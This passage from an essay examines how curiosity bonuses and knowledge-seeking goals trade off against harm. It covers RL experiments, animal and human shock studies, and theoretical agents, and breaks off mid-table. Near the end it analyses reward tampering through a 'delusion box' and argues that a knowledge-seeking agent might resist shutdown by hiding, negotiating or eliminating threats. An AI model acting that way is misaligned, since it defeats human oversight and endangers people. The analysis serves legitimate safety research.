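Pathak and colleagues designed their bonus to address this problem. They give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, but it doesn't need to, because it doesn't control the leaves and they don't affect it. A network that only has to identify the agent's actions can ignore them. To test this, they replaced 40 per cent of what their agent saw in a maze from the game *Doom* with white noise. The agent still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had managed the same maze without the noise.

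The protection is weaker if the agent can produce the noise itself. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent's actions now affected the picture, so tracking the picture could help a network identify those actions. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently with enough training.

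Random network distillation avoids part of the problem because the target network always gives the same output for the same picture, so there is always a right answer for the predictor to learn. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues compared this bonus with one for failing to predict what would happen next. They set the game to repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose, so an agent near the boundary between two rooms couldn't tell whether its next step would take it across. The agent with the second bonus ended up moving back and forth between the two rooms and averaged only 400 points.

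*Beyond Noisy-TVs* still describes exploration that reliably withstands such noise as an open problem. This matters for an agent that can come to harm, because the source of the noise may be dangerous.

### Danger in video games

In early experiments, curious game-playing agents were sometimes cautious and sometimes reckless. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it received no penalty for dying. The researchers suggest it did so because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game and soon has nothing left there to be curious about.

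Most learning programs treat the end of a game as the end of all reward, which in itself discourages dying. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues removed that signal, so that death became just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". Their agents mostly avoided it, because dying sent them back to the start, which they could already predict well. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a long game produces patterns of bricks that the agent hasn't seen before, and running out of lives restores the familiar wall.

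The agents' caution therefore depended on how the games restarted. If a game had put the player somewhere new after each death, dying would have earned a bonus.

The agents that used random network distillation received both game rewards and a bonus. Burda and colleagues noticed that once these agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such situations may have stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had experienced them less often than safer ones.

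This fits the override condition, because with no more task reward within reach, even a small bonus could determine what the agent did. But it is weak evidence that curiosity can outweigh a penalty, because *Montezuma's Revenge* takes away no points for a lost life. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*, where some hazards do take away points. The agent averaged −3 in that game and the same algorithm without the bonus averaged 0, but this difference is too small to be conclusive.

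Some settings also made danger matter less. Burda and colleagues limited each game reward to between −1 and 1, a common way to stabilise training, and gave it twice the weight of the bonus. Under that rule, the robot's mild damage of 20 and severe damage of 100 would both count as a penalty of 1 before weighting. They did not limit the bonus this way, but divided it by a running estimate of how much the agent's total bonus varied, to keep its scale steady. This can partly offset the fading. In the 54-environment study, by contrast, they gave the bonus a hundredth of the game reward's weight when combining the two, and said they hadn't tuned this.

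They also included curiosity bonuses earned after the game was over in the agent's estimate of future reward. They justify this with the example of Alice, who is attempting a difficult jump to reach what she thinks is a secret room. If she assumed she could find nothing new after the game ended, she might be too cautious to try, even though she would lose only the time it takes to play back to the same point. Agents whose estimates included these later bonuses explored more rooms.

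Burda and colleagues counted an agent's future curiosity rewards even after a game ended. They didn't do the same for game rewards, because an agent could then collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat the process forever. In their example, a player called Alice risks dying to look for a secret room, since she would only have to replay the game. Her reasoning is sensible in a game, but a robot that falls down a lift shaft can't start again.

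### Lava and ice

More recently, *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested curious agents in a grid of walls, slippery ice and lava, where unpredictability and danger were close together. Ice could carry the agent somewhere it hadn't meant to go, and lava killed it and ended the episode. The agent started in a corner and had to get past a bottleneck of walls and lava to explore the rest of the grid. It could then take a short cut across the ice or a longer, more reliable route.

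They compared three rewards, each of which can serve as a bonus:

- Novelty is higher for states that the agent has visited less often.
- Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's probabilities for what its actions will do.
- Empowerment measures how much control the agent has over what happens next. If each of three actions reliably leads to a different state, it is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. If the next state doesn't depend on the action, it is zero.

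Aubret and colleagues say the idea of empowerment came from a search for a simple drive that would help an organism survive. They report that empowerment might explain the fear of being hurt, since an injured animal can do less.

The first agents kept a table of how often each action had led from one state to another. Mantiuk and colleagues ran each agent five times, for 10,000 steps each time. The agent that maximised information gain discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The agent that maximised empowerment never died, but never left its starting state. An agent that maximised the sum of the two explored most of the grid, avoided places it couldn't control once it had recognised them, and discovered more states per death than the others.

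The agents often treated randomness as something they had yet to learn, although a bonus for information gain should in theory resist the noisy television problem. Once an agent knows the odds of slipping on ice, another slip teaches it almost nothing, so the bonus should fade. The same failure occurred in a separate test without lethal hazards, where an agent was so drawn to randomly moving walls that it rarely reached its goal.

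Mantiuk and colleagues also tested agents that learned their own description of the grid from images, over a million steps. Combining the two rewards helped these agents too, but the benefit was less clear. None of the agents exploring the lava and ice received an explicit penalty for damage, so the experiment doesn't measure how large a penalty would have kept the curious agents alive. It does suggest that a reward for control can partly substitute for a penalty, because lava and ice both reduce control. A reward for control wouldn't help with a hazard that left the agent's control intact, such as an action that harmed someone else.

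### A pain signal that encourages exploring

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) found that a signal they called pain helped agents explore. The agents explored a seven-by-seven grid where nothing could damage them. One square held food, which gave a reward of 1 for each step an agent spent there.

Each agent calculated a score called happiness from up to three components: the reward, how the result compared with what the agent had expected, and how it compared with a fixed standard. A negative score counted as a "noxious" observation and any other score as "harmless". The agent used these observations to estimate the probability that it was in a hidden state of pain, then subtracted a multiple of that probability from its happiness. With the settings for normal pain, one noxious observation raises the estimate from about 22 per cent to 70 per cent, while a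 harmless one lowers it to about 6 per cent. With the settings for chronic pain, each observation is equally likely whether or not the agent is in pain, so the estimate stays at about 78 per cent whatever the agent observes.

Petrowski and Gašić searched for the best settings for each type of agent and averaged the results over 300 runs. In one experiment, agents lived for 5,000 steps and the food moved every 1,250. Without pain, agents whose happiness depended only on the reward spent an average of 1,587 steps at the food. They spent 3,102 with normal pain and 4,143 with chronic pain. Pain made little difference to agents that used all three components of happiness. They averaged 4,195 steps without pain and 4,236 with chronic pain.

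This is probably because pain lowers the score of whatever the agent has just tried without success, which makes untried actions look better by comparison. The override condition depends on the difference in harm between exploring and not exploring. If staying out of the room caused the robot an expected 5 units of pain that it could avoid by going in, it would go in for a bonus above 1 instead of above 6. The grid had no hazards, so the experiment can't show whether curiosity would have outweighed a pain signal that marked real damage.

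### How much weight does learning need?

Designers might respond to all this by making the bonus very small. The trouble is that an agent with too little curiosity may never learn what it needs to know. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, worked out how much is enough for agents that use active inference, a framework that combines the wish to learn and the wish to do well in a single score. For each action $x$, the agent calculates

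$$\beta\, I(x) - h(x)$$

where $I(x)$ is the information it expects to gain, $h(x)$ is the penalty it expects, and $\beta$ is the weight on curiosity. It then takes the action with the highest score. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's beliefs converge on the truth if at every step

$$\beta \ge \min_x \frac{h(x)}{I(x)}$$

This closely resembles the override condition. It requires at least one action whose information is worth its expected penalty. Without such an action, the agent may keep choosing actions that look good now and learn nothing from them.

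The condition only has to hold for the action with the lowest penalty per unit of information, so a safe way to learn meets it for any positive weight $\beta$ on curiosity. Suppose the robot can look through a dirty window and gain half a unit of information at no risk, or go in and gain a full unit with an expected penalty of 10. It will prefer the window as long as $\beta$ is below 20. Above 20 it will go in, because the extra half unit is then worth more than 10. The condition sets a minimum for curiosity but no maximum, so it doesn't prevent the agent from having too much.

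Li and colleagues recognise that too much curiosity can make an agent perform worse. Their upper bound on regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best result, rises with the weight given to curiosity. In a simple test with weights from 0.3 to 6, larger weights led to more regret once the agent had enough curiosity to learn.

They also simulated sensors that had to track a chemical plume without exceeding the level at which they stop giving useful readings. The less informative the readings were about what the agent was trying to learn, the more weight curiosity needed. The simulation penalized exceeding that level, so a large enough weight on curiosity could still override the penalty.

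They recommend starting with a large weight on curiosity and reducing it as the agent becomes more confident. This is sensible for limiting regret, but it can conflict with their own condition. As the agent learns, there is less information left to gain, so the lowest penalty per unit of information tends to rise unless the penalties also fall. The condition may then require a larger weight.

Li and colleagues warn that their guarantees are not general assurances of safety. If the robot's room had no window and the robot could learn only by going in, any weight large enough to satisfy their condition would also cancel out the penalty for damage.

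## Do people and animals accept pain to satisfy curiosity?

Designers choose how much weight a robot gives to curiosity, but psychologists have to measure it in rats and people. They do this by making curiosity conflict with the wish to avoid pain. For nearly a century, they have used electric shocks mild enough to give repeatedly.

### Rats at an electrified grid

The psychologist H. W. Nissen gave rats an interesting place to explore, but they had to take a shock to reach it. His study appears in *Animal Motivation* (Warden, 1931), which collects several years of experiments on albino rats at Columbia University. Each rat started in an entrance box and could leave only by walking over a grid that delivered a current of 0.047 milliamperes. On the far side was a box of winding paths containing wood shavings, wooden blocks, corks and a rubber mat.

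Each rat first crossed four times without the current and once with it, so it had experienced both the box and the shock. Nissen then counted its crossings for 20 minutes, letting it explore for 8 to 10 seconds after each crossing before returning it to the start. The 20 rats, all male, crossed an average of 6 times each.

Rats crossed the grid a few times even when the other side held nothing they needed. Well-fed rats averaged 2.7 crossings to reach food, rats with plenty of water averaged 3.7 to reach more, and sexually active males averaged 2.95 to reach an empty compartment. The chance to explore therefore added 2.3 to 3.3 crossings. Nissen acknowledged that this result wasn't fully reliable statistically, because individual rats varied so much. His rats also had about six times as much space beyond the grid as the others, so they may have crossed partly for the exercise, though he thought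 this unlikely because they came from cages with plenty of room to run.

The group made 48 crossings in the first five minutes and 20 in the last five. Fading novelty would produce this decline, but so would a growing reluctance to take the shock.

Warden compared exploration with the other drives his laboratory had measured using the same current. The table gives the highest average for each drive among rats of the standard age.

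| Drive | Condition of the rats | Average crossings in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maternal | About 15 hours after giving birth | 22.4 |
| Thirst | One day without water | 20.4 |
| Hunger | Three days without food | 18.2 |
| Sex | Males one day after mating, females in heat | 13.8 |
| Exploration | No special deprivation | 6.0 |

Warden concluded that exploration was clearly the weakest drive. But his laboratory had tested thirst and hunger at several levels of deprivation and used the highest score for each, while it tested exploration only once, in rats that had not been deprived of opportunities to explore. Nissen suspected that rats kept for a while in a small, opaque box would have crossed more often. Without deprivation, rats of both sexes averaged 4.1 crossings for water and 2.4 for food, both fewer than for exploration.

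The experiment shows that rats will probably accept some mild shocks to explore. It doesn't show how strong a shock would stop them, because the current never changed. It also doesn't show that they explored just for the sake of exploring, since a rat in an unfamiliar place may find food or a way out.

### Pens that might give a shock

Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, tested whether people would expose themselves to something unpleasant to get information with no apparent use. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes how 54 college students found pens in a laboratory, supposedly left over from an earlier experiment. The researchers told the students they could click the pens to pass the time until the real task began.

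Some students saw five pens with red stickers, which they knew would give a shock, and five with green stickers, which they knew were safe. The others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some had batteries and some didn't. On average, students with yellow pens clicked about five, while students who knew which pens were which clicked about two red ones and one green one.

Uncertainty made students click more pens, but it may not have made them accept many more shocks. If half the yellow pens were live, five clicks would produce about two and a half shocks, compared with two for the students who knew which pens were live. Those students also preferred the painful pens to the safe ones. Perhaps they were bored, or they wanted to know what the shock felt like, since the red stickers only marked which pens would give one.

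In a second experiment, students saw ten pens of each colour and again clicked more of the uncertain pens than of either other kind. The result is harder to attribute to a chance difference between groups, because the same students saw all three kinds.

Hsee and Ruan then replaced the shocks with sounds. Students saw 48 buttons on a screen. Some were labelled as playing running water, some were labelled as playing nails on a chalkboard, and those with a question mark were equally likely to play either. Students whose buttons mostly had question marks clicked about 39, and those whose buttons were mostly labelled clicked about 28. The first group was less happy afterwards, and so were students who clicked more.

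In an online experiment, people could click on obscured pictures to reveal centipedes, cockroaches and other unpleasant bugs. Again, those who faced uncertain outcomes clicked more and felt worse. But people who were asked to predict how they would feel about their choice clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier overall.

That last result complicates Hsee and Ruan's conclusion that people have an inherent desire to resolve uncertainty, whatever the consequences. If people had already fully considered the unpleasant consequences and simply valued the answer more, asking them to predict their feelings should have changed little. Some of them seem to have clicked without thinking about how they would feel. Hsee and Ruan also say that curious people don't always weigh drawbacks against benefits.

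The research blog Data Colada failed to replicate a different claim about curiosity, that feeling curious makes someone more likely to choose a luxurious gym over an ordinary one. In its study of 3,007 people, the effect appeared only when the instructions told curious participants to choose in an exploratory frame of mind. The study involved no pain and no information to uncover, so it neither supports nor undermines the pen experiments.

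### Magic tricks at the risk of a shock

Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) ran a stronger test in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, telling people exactly what they were risking and measuring how curious they were. They showed people short films of magic tricks and asked how much they wanted to know the secret. A wheel of fortune then showed the chance of winning a gamble, which ranged from 16.7 to 83.3 per cent. People who accepted the gamble might learn the secret after the experiment if they won, but could expect an electric shock if they lost. People who refused would get neither.

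The researchers calibrated the shock and demonstrated it beforehand, so participants knew what it felt like. The electrodes they wore throughout were a constant reminder of it. In other trials the prize was food, and participants had not eaten for a while before they arrived.

The 32 participants in the first experiment accepted fewer gambles as the probability of a shock rose, and more as their curiosity rose. On the scales the researchers used, a one-unit increase in the shock probability cut the odds of acceptance by more than half, while a one-unit increase in the rating of the prize, whether a secret or food, roughly doubled the odds. The researchers found no clear difference between the two kinds of prize.

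To test whether curious people had underestimated the risk, the researchers asked a further 29 people to estimate their chance of winning before each decision. These estimates followed the odds on the wheel and showed no sign of depending on curiosity. For the magic tricks, the data favoured, by about 175 to 1, a model in which curiosity had no effect on the estimates.

A third group of 61 people made similar choices in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. They too accepted more gambles when they were more curious and fewer when a shock was more likely. The striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, was more active when they accepted a gamble, whether for food or to satisfy curiosity. This fits the idea that the brain treats an answer as a kind of reward, but it is weak evidence because the same region can be active for different reasons.

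The odds give a rough idea of how much someone must value a secret to accept. Suppose a person values it at $K$ and counts the shock as a loss of $H$. If the chance of a shock is $p$ and the gamble always ends in either the secret or the shock, the person should accept when

$$\frac{K}{H} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the gamble to be worthwhile, the secret's value must be at least a fifth of the shock's harm when the risk is lowest (16.7 per cent), and at least five times the harm when the risk is highest (83.3 per cent). Someone who accepts the safest gambles but refuses the riskiest is therefore weighing the pain against the value of the secret, as an agent does when it maximises a weighted sum.

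### Useless answers that hurt

Information can also be painful in itself. In the 2026 brain-imaging study *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues had people pump up balloons in a computer game. Players earned more points for a bigger balloon, but none if it burst. After each round, they could choose to see how far they could have pumped the balloon. Knowing this didn't help in later rounds, because the limit changed at random, and they might have to wait up to six seconds to see it.

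The researchers analysed data from 38 people playing for points. When players looked after a win, they nearly always learned that they could have won more. Players often chose to look anyway, which is the reverse of information avoidance, and felt worse afterwards. They received no extra money for their points, so a missed opportunity did not affect what they took home.

### Pressing on an injury

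People often accept pain to learn something useful. Someone recovering from a broken leg may put a little weight on it to find out whether it has healed. *Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this choice.

The agent in the model doesn't know whether it is injured. It can probe the injury as many times as it likes before choosing to rest or return to a demanding activity. Either choice ends the episode. The payoffs are as follows.

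| Action | If healthy | If injured |
|---|---|---|
| Return to activity | +100 | −400 |
| Rest | −100 | +100 |
| Probe | 0 | −4 |

Resting while healthy has a penalty because the agent misses the chance to gather what its body needs. Each probe gives a noisy signal, which the agent uses to update its belief by Bayes's theorem.

Suppose the agent thinks it has an even chance of being injured. Returning to activity is worth −150 on average and resting is worth 0, so without more information it should rest. If it knew its true condition, it would always choose correctly and average 100, so it can gain up to 100 from information. Each probe causes an expected 2 units of pain. If the noise is normally distributed, deciding after just one noisy probe would raise the average payoff to about 14 before subtracting the pain. In the simulations, the agent probed repeatedly until it was confident enough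 to return to activity or rest.

The agent accepts a small pain because it may prevent a much larger loss, as the argument for subordination implies. Curiosity therefore doesn't override harm avoidance here. The model also shows how avoiding pain can go wrong. In one set of simulations, the injury had already healed, and the agent could wait instead of probing it. Waiting carried little or no penalty but gave the agent very little information. By a standard measure for such signals, it would have to wait 36 times to learn as much as it could from one probe.

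When the penalty for probing an injury was 4 units, the agent usually probed, discovered that it had recovered and returned to activity. When the penalty rose to 16, it preferred to wait, rested more often and continued to believe it was injured for much longer. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that chronic pain may sometimes develop this way, because people who avoid moving an injured back don't find out that it has healed. They also found that an agent that began too certain it was injured could remain wrong for a long time, while an injured agent that began too optimistic suffered more pain from probing.

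The model explains how such behaviour could make sense, but it isn't evidence that people reason this way. Mahajan and colleagues chose the payoffs rather arbitrarily and haven't yet fitted the model to data from patients or animals. They also left out healing and further damage during an episode, so probing in the model can hurt but can't make the injury worse. Including the risk of further damage, such as from putting weight on a broken leg, would make probing less attractive.

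### Boredom, misfiring or a wish to know

The pens and the magic tricks are harder to explain as instrumental curiosity, because the answers had no obvious use.

Boredom probably accounts for some of the clicking. The students had nothing else to do, and bored people can welcome even a shock. Those who knew which pens would shock them still tried some. But they clicked fewer pens than the students who didn't know, and both groups were waiting, so boredom doesn't seem to explain all of the clicking. It also explains little about the magic tricks, since those participants had a task to do and took more risks for the secrets they most wanted to know.

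The students may instead have wanted to relieve the stress of not knowing. In a University College London experiment reported by PsyPost, people guessed whether rocks had snakes under them and sometimes received shocks. They found it more stressful not to know whether a shock was coming than to know that it was. If a shock is coming anyway, finding out can relieve that stress. But a student who left the yellow pens alone would never have received a shock, so this relief can't have been the main reason for clicking.

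Another possibility is that instrumental curiosity misfired, because the evolved appetite for surprise that Nagel describes is useful in general but not in every case. Some support comes from *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), in which Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents that explored many different environments guided only by internal rewards. Agents that sought a combination of novelty and information gain learned their surroundings well, and the same combination helped agents collect ordinary rewards. Such an urge could therefore be useful overall even if it sometimes led someone to click a shock pen.

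Nissen had a similar idea about his rats. He suggested that hunger and other needs first make a young animal move around at random, and that novelty becomes attractive because it often leads to something the animal needs. Alternatively, he suggested that the senses have a basic tendency to seek stimulation, much as muscles need exercise.

Curiosity can be a misfiring and still be terminal, because "misfiring" describes where the urge came from and "terminal" describes how it works now. Someone can want to know how a trick works without expecting to gain anything from it, whatever made people curious in the first place.

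The magic-trick experiments are the best evidence that curiosity itself can make people more willing to risk pain. Participants saw the odds before every decision and judged them accurately, and they were more willing to risk a shock when they were more curious. Participants in the pen and insect experiments are more likely to have acted without thinking. The magic-trick experiments still don't rule out every practical motive, since someone might want to learn the secret to enjoy explaining it to friends.

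### What mild shocks can show

People accept a small risk of a shock for a useless answer, and they accept more such risks as their curiosity rises, which random mistakes wouldn't explain. If avoiding pain strictly dominated curiosity, they would refuse even a small risk, however curious they were. Strict dominance is therefore false as a description of people in general when the pain is mild.

Avoiding harm could still take priority over curiosity. Pain usually warns of damage, but people in a university laboratory have good reason to expect that a demonstrated shock won't injure them. Someone could accept that shock to learn how a magic trick works and still refuse any risk of losing a finger, no matter how curious they were.

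In the magic-trick gambles, people became more reluctant as the shock became more likely, even though the shock itself stayed the same. This doesn't fit a pure limit, under which people would ignore pain until it reached some threshold. They might still have a limit, weighing mild pain against curiosity but refusing serious injury outright.

People might equally have no fixed limit on the harm they would risk to satisfy curiosity. Suppose someone values a secret at three times the badness of a shock, and considers a broken leg 10,000 times as bad as the shock. If they decided by a weighted sum, they would accept a 50 per cent chance of the shock but refuse even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the broken leg. So if people refused to risk a broken leg for the secret of a magic trick, we still couldn't tell whether avoiding serious harm always came first for them or just carried a large weight.

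To tell these apart, researchers would have to offer far more valuable knowledge along with a real danger of injury, which they can't ethically do. People do choose to explore dangerous terrain, and the Association for Psychological Science mentions earlier research that attributes some of this to curiosity. But explorers may also want fame, money or excitement, and some underestimate the danger, so their choices don't show how much harm they would accept for knowledge alone.

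## Would an agent that wanted only knowledge avoid harm?

The people in the shock experiments wanted an answer, but they also wanted to avoid pain. Some computer scientists have studied a more extreme case, an agent that wants knowledge for its own sake (terminal curiosity) and has no other goal. Such an agent still has one strong reason to be cautious, because it can't learn anything more if it destroys itself.

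### An agent without rewards

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau (2011) started from AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A teacher must supply the rewards. Orseau removed the teacher and gave the agent the goal of exploring its world as fully as possible. No real computer could run either agent exactly, but they show what an agent with a given goal would do if its intelligence were not a limit.

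The knowledge-seeking agent keeps track of which environments are consistent with everything it has seen. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau write $\rho(h)$ for the total weight of those environments after a history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent tries to make $\rho(h)$ as small as possible by some future time, which means ruling out as many environments as it can. Suppose it has eight equally likely maps of a building. Looking through a window would leave four and reduce the total weight from 1 to 1/2. Looking at a floor plan on the wall would leave one and reduce the total weight to 1/8, so the agent looks at the floor plan.

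This works if every candidate environment predicts exactly one observation for each action. If the world contains randomness, $\rho(h)$ becomes the probability of what the agent has seen, and it also shrinks when the agent watches static, because any particular sequence of static is very improbable. This is the noisy-television problem. Orseau acknowledged in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

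### Counting changes of mind

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed the problem by changing what the agent maximises. The new agent seeks information gain, which measures how much an observation changes its beliefs about which environment it is in. Before it acts, it can calculate only the expected gain. Let $\nu$ stand for a possible environment, $a$ for an action and $e$ for an observation that might follow. The expected information gain is

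$$I(a) = \sum_e P(e \mid a) \sum_\nu P(\nu \mid e, a)\, \log_2 \frac{P(\nu \mid e, a)}{P(\nu)}$$

The inner sum compares the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, and is zero if the observation doesn't change them. The outer sum averages this over everything the agent might observe. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose a robot finds a machine that dispenses red and blue balls. It might be model A, which dispenses red 80 per cent of the time, or model B, which dispenses red 20 per cent of the time. The robot considers the two equally likely, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If it presses the button and gets a red ball, it uses Bayes's theorem to raise its probability for model A to 0.8, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A blue ball would raise its probability for model B to 0.8 and leave the same uncertainty. The expected information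 gain from one press is therefore about 0.28 bits.

A second press adds only about 0.18 bits on average. If the two balls have different colours, the robot returns to its starting even odds on the two models. The second ball still changes the robot's beliefs, but it leaves the robot less certain than it was after the first. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Planning to Be Surprised* that information gains add up only on average, so an agent can treat them like ordinary rewards when it plans ahead but can't simply total them afterwards. However often the robot presses the button, it can't expect to gain more than 1 bit about which model it has, because it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

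### Why static teaches nothing

Next to the machine is a screen that shows one of 256 patterns at random, each equally likely. The robot already knows this. Sun and colleagues' derivation leads to another way of writing the formula, which explains why the robot ignores the screen:

$$I(a) = H(e \mid a) - \sum_\nu P(\nu)\, H(e \mid \nu, a)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is how unpredictable the next observation is to the robot. The second is how unpredictable it would remain, on average, if the robot knew which environment it was in. The difference is the unpredictability that comes from the robot not knowing its environment.

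| | Ball machine | Random screen |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of the next observation | 1 bit | 8 bits |
| Part that is noise | 0.72 bits | 8 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |

An agent that seeks unpredictable observations watches the screen, while one that seeks information gain presses the button. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two goals are the same if nothing in the world is random, because the noise term is then zero. The 2011 agent's fault therefore appears only where there is noise.

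Orseau and colleagues report toy experiments in which their agent behaved as the theory predicted. In later, more detailed experiments, described in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter put simplified versions of these agents in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward with a probability of 75 per cent.

In one version, the agents knew the layout of the maze and had to learn only where the dispenser was. Once they found it, the random payouts were the only unpredictable thing left. The agents that sought unpredictability stayed to watch the payouts. The agent that sought information had nothing more to learn, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more than the others.

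The difference was much larger when the agents also had to learn the layout. In one run, the information-seeking agent came across the dispenser within 36 steps, ignored the reward and moved on. By step 440, it had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze.

The environment also subtracted 10 points for walking into a wall, but points did not count toward this agent's goal. Its only reason to avoid a collision was that it would waste a step and learn nothing, since it could already sense the walls beside it. Aslanides and colleagues scored the knowledge-seeking agents by how much of the maze they explored, so we can't tell from the results how often they hit the walls. The maze also contained no traps.

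### Why a trap is worth avoiding

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that traps don't exist. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that accompanies these experiments, explains this assumption, called ergodicity, as a guarantee that an agent can always move around freely without making a mistake it can't recover from. Theories of knowledge-seeking agents don't assume this, so they have to account for traps.

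Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, although it has no pain signal and no explicit goal of staying alive. The reason is that it plans for all the information it can get over its lifetime. Sun and colleagues write the value of an action for an agent with $\tau$ steps left as

$$Q_\tau(a) = I(a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\tau-1}\right]$$

where $V_{\tau-1}$ is the most information the agent can expect to gain in its remaining steps, given where the action has taken it. In a trap where nothing new ever happens, that second term is zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, reach a much less comforting result for agents that must be sure of learning how to get the most reward.

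The difference between wanting knowledge and wanting successful predictions matters here. An agent that wanted only to predict well might jump into a dark pit, where it could predict perfectly that it would see darkness. Orseau raises this possibility in the MIRI interview and says that the knowledge-seeking agent would give such an action no value. In the pit, it would still be ignorant of everything outside and would have lost any chance to find out.

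An agent that wants only knowledge has more reason to enter a trap if it learns something by entering. Suppose the agent would learn 1 bit by jumping into a pit, and can learn 0.1 bits per step by exploring elsewhere. If it has a fixed lifespan and can jump at any time, its best plan is to explore elsewhere until the last step and then jump, because by then it has no future learning to lose.

Discounting can make the agent jump sooner. Sun and colleagues interpret the discount factor as the chance that the agent gets to continue after each step. With a factor of 0.99, exploring elsewhere for one step and then jumping is worth 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09 bits, more than the 1 bit from jumping now. With a factor of 0.8, it is worth only 0.9 bits, so the agent jumps at once. Even with a factor of 0.99, the agent will jump once it has so little left to learn elsewhere that exploring there yields less than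 0.01 bits per step.

The agent must also recognise the trap. If it gives a ledge only a tiny probability of collapsing, it will treat the ledge as nearly safe, even if the ledge is actually likely to collapse. Planning far ahead is also difficult, because the computing time of Sun and colleagues' exact method grows exponentially with the number of steps it considers. With four actions and two possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering about a billion sequences. Aslanides and colleagues' agents looked only six steps ahead and estimated the values by sampling. A practical agent may therefore seriously underestimate how much learning a trap would prevent.

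### Knowledge that the agent can't fake

An agent may also end its useful exploration by deceiving itself. Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would use a "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. For example, a robot would have one if it could put any picture in front of its camera.

An agent that maximises reward would program the box to show it the maximum reward, which they set at 1. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than $P$, while leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1 - P)$. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

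$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If it could otherwise expect a reward of 0.5, it needs to be only about 67 per cent sure that the box exists. An agent with a goal would show itself the observations that count as success. An agent that wanted to make correct predictions would feed itself a predictable sequence and stop observing the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent wrote the program in the box, so it already knows what the program will show it, and seeing the result can't rule out any more environments. While it watches, it also misses real observations that could rule some out. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent would not use the box consistently, though it might try the box to find out what it does. In the MIRI interview, Orseau adds that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal with this protection, but says he isn't completely sure.

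The argument is persuasive for the ideal agent, but Ring and Orseau present it mostly informally rather than as a proof, and it relies on unlimited computing power. A real agent can write a program without knowing what it will print. It could fill its camera with the results of a long calculation and be surprised by every one, although it would learn nothing from them about the outside world.

The ideal agent judges each plan by what it would learn, but an agent trained with a curiosity bonus receives a number meant to measure learning. The trained agent may be able to raise this number by tampering with whatever calculates it, which would make the bonus as easy to fake as any other reward.

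### Staying alive in order to learn

Ring and Orseau next suppose that the environment can rewrite or delete the agent's program. The knowledge-seeking agent now has a reason to protect itself, because it needs a working program to keep choosing informative actions. They say this makes it somewhat more timid. It still doesn't act only to survive, because it would learn very little by staying somewhere safe. A pure survival agent, by contrast, may at some point stop exploring permanently because it believes that a certain action would briefly delete it.

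They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad, human-like abilities) because it does what its designers intended, which is to learn about the real world. This shows that the agent pursues its intended goal, but not that the goal is safe for anyone else.

The agent's self-protection could make it dangerous. If people plan to switch it off permanently, the switch is another trap, so the agent has a reason to stop them from using it. Ring and Orseau mention several ways an agent with a different goal might reach a safe state, including hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats. A knowledge-seeking agent could use the same methods. It would choose whichever let it learn the most, without considering the harm to the people it treated as threats.

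### Pain that costs no knowledge

The formula for information gain has no term for damage. Damage counts only if it reduces what the agent can learn later. The robot at the door, from the earlier example, estimates a one-in-five chance that the room holds a tool. If the robot wants only knowledge, the tool is useless to it, but finding out whether the tool is there would give it 0.72 bits of information. Suppose it can go in now or never, and that it learns 0.1 bits per hour elsewhere during a fixed working life. Entering still carries a one-in-ten chance of damage.

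| Result of damage | Learning lost if it happens | Expected loss | Does the robot go in? |
|---|---|---|---|
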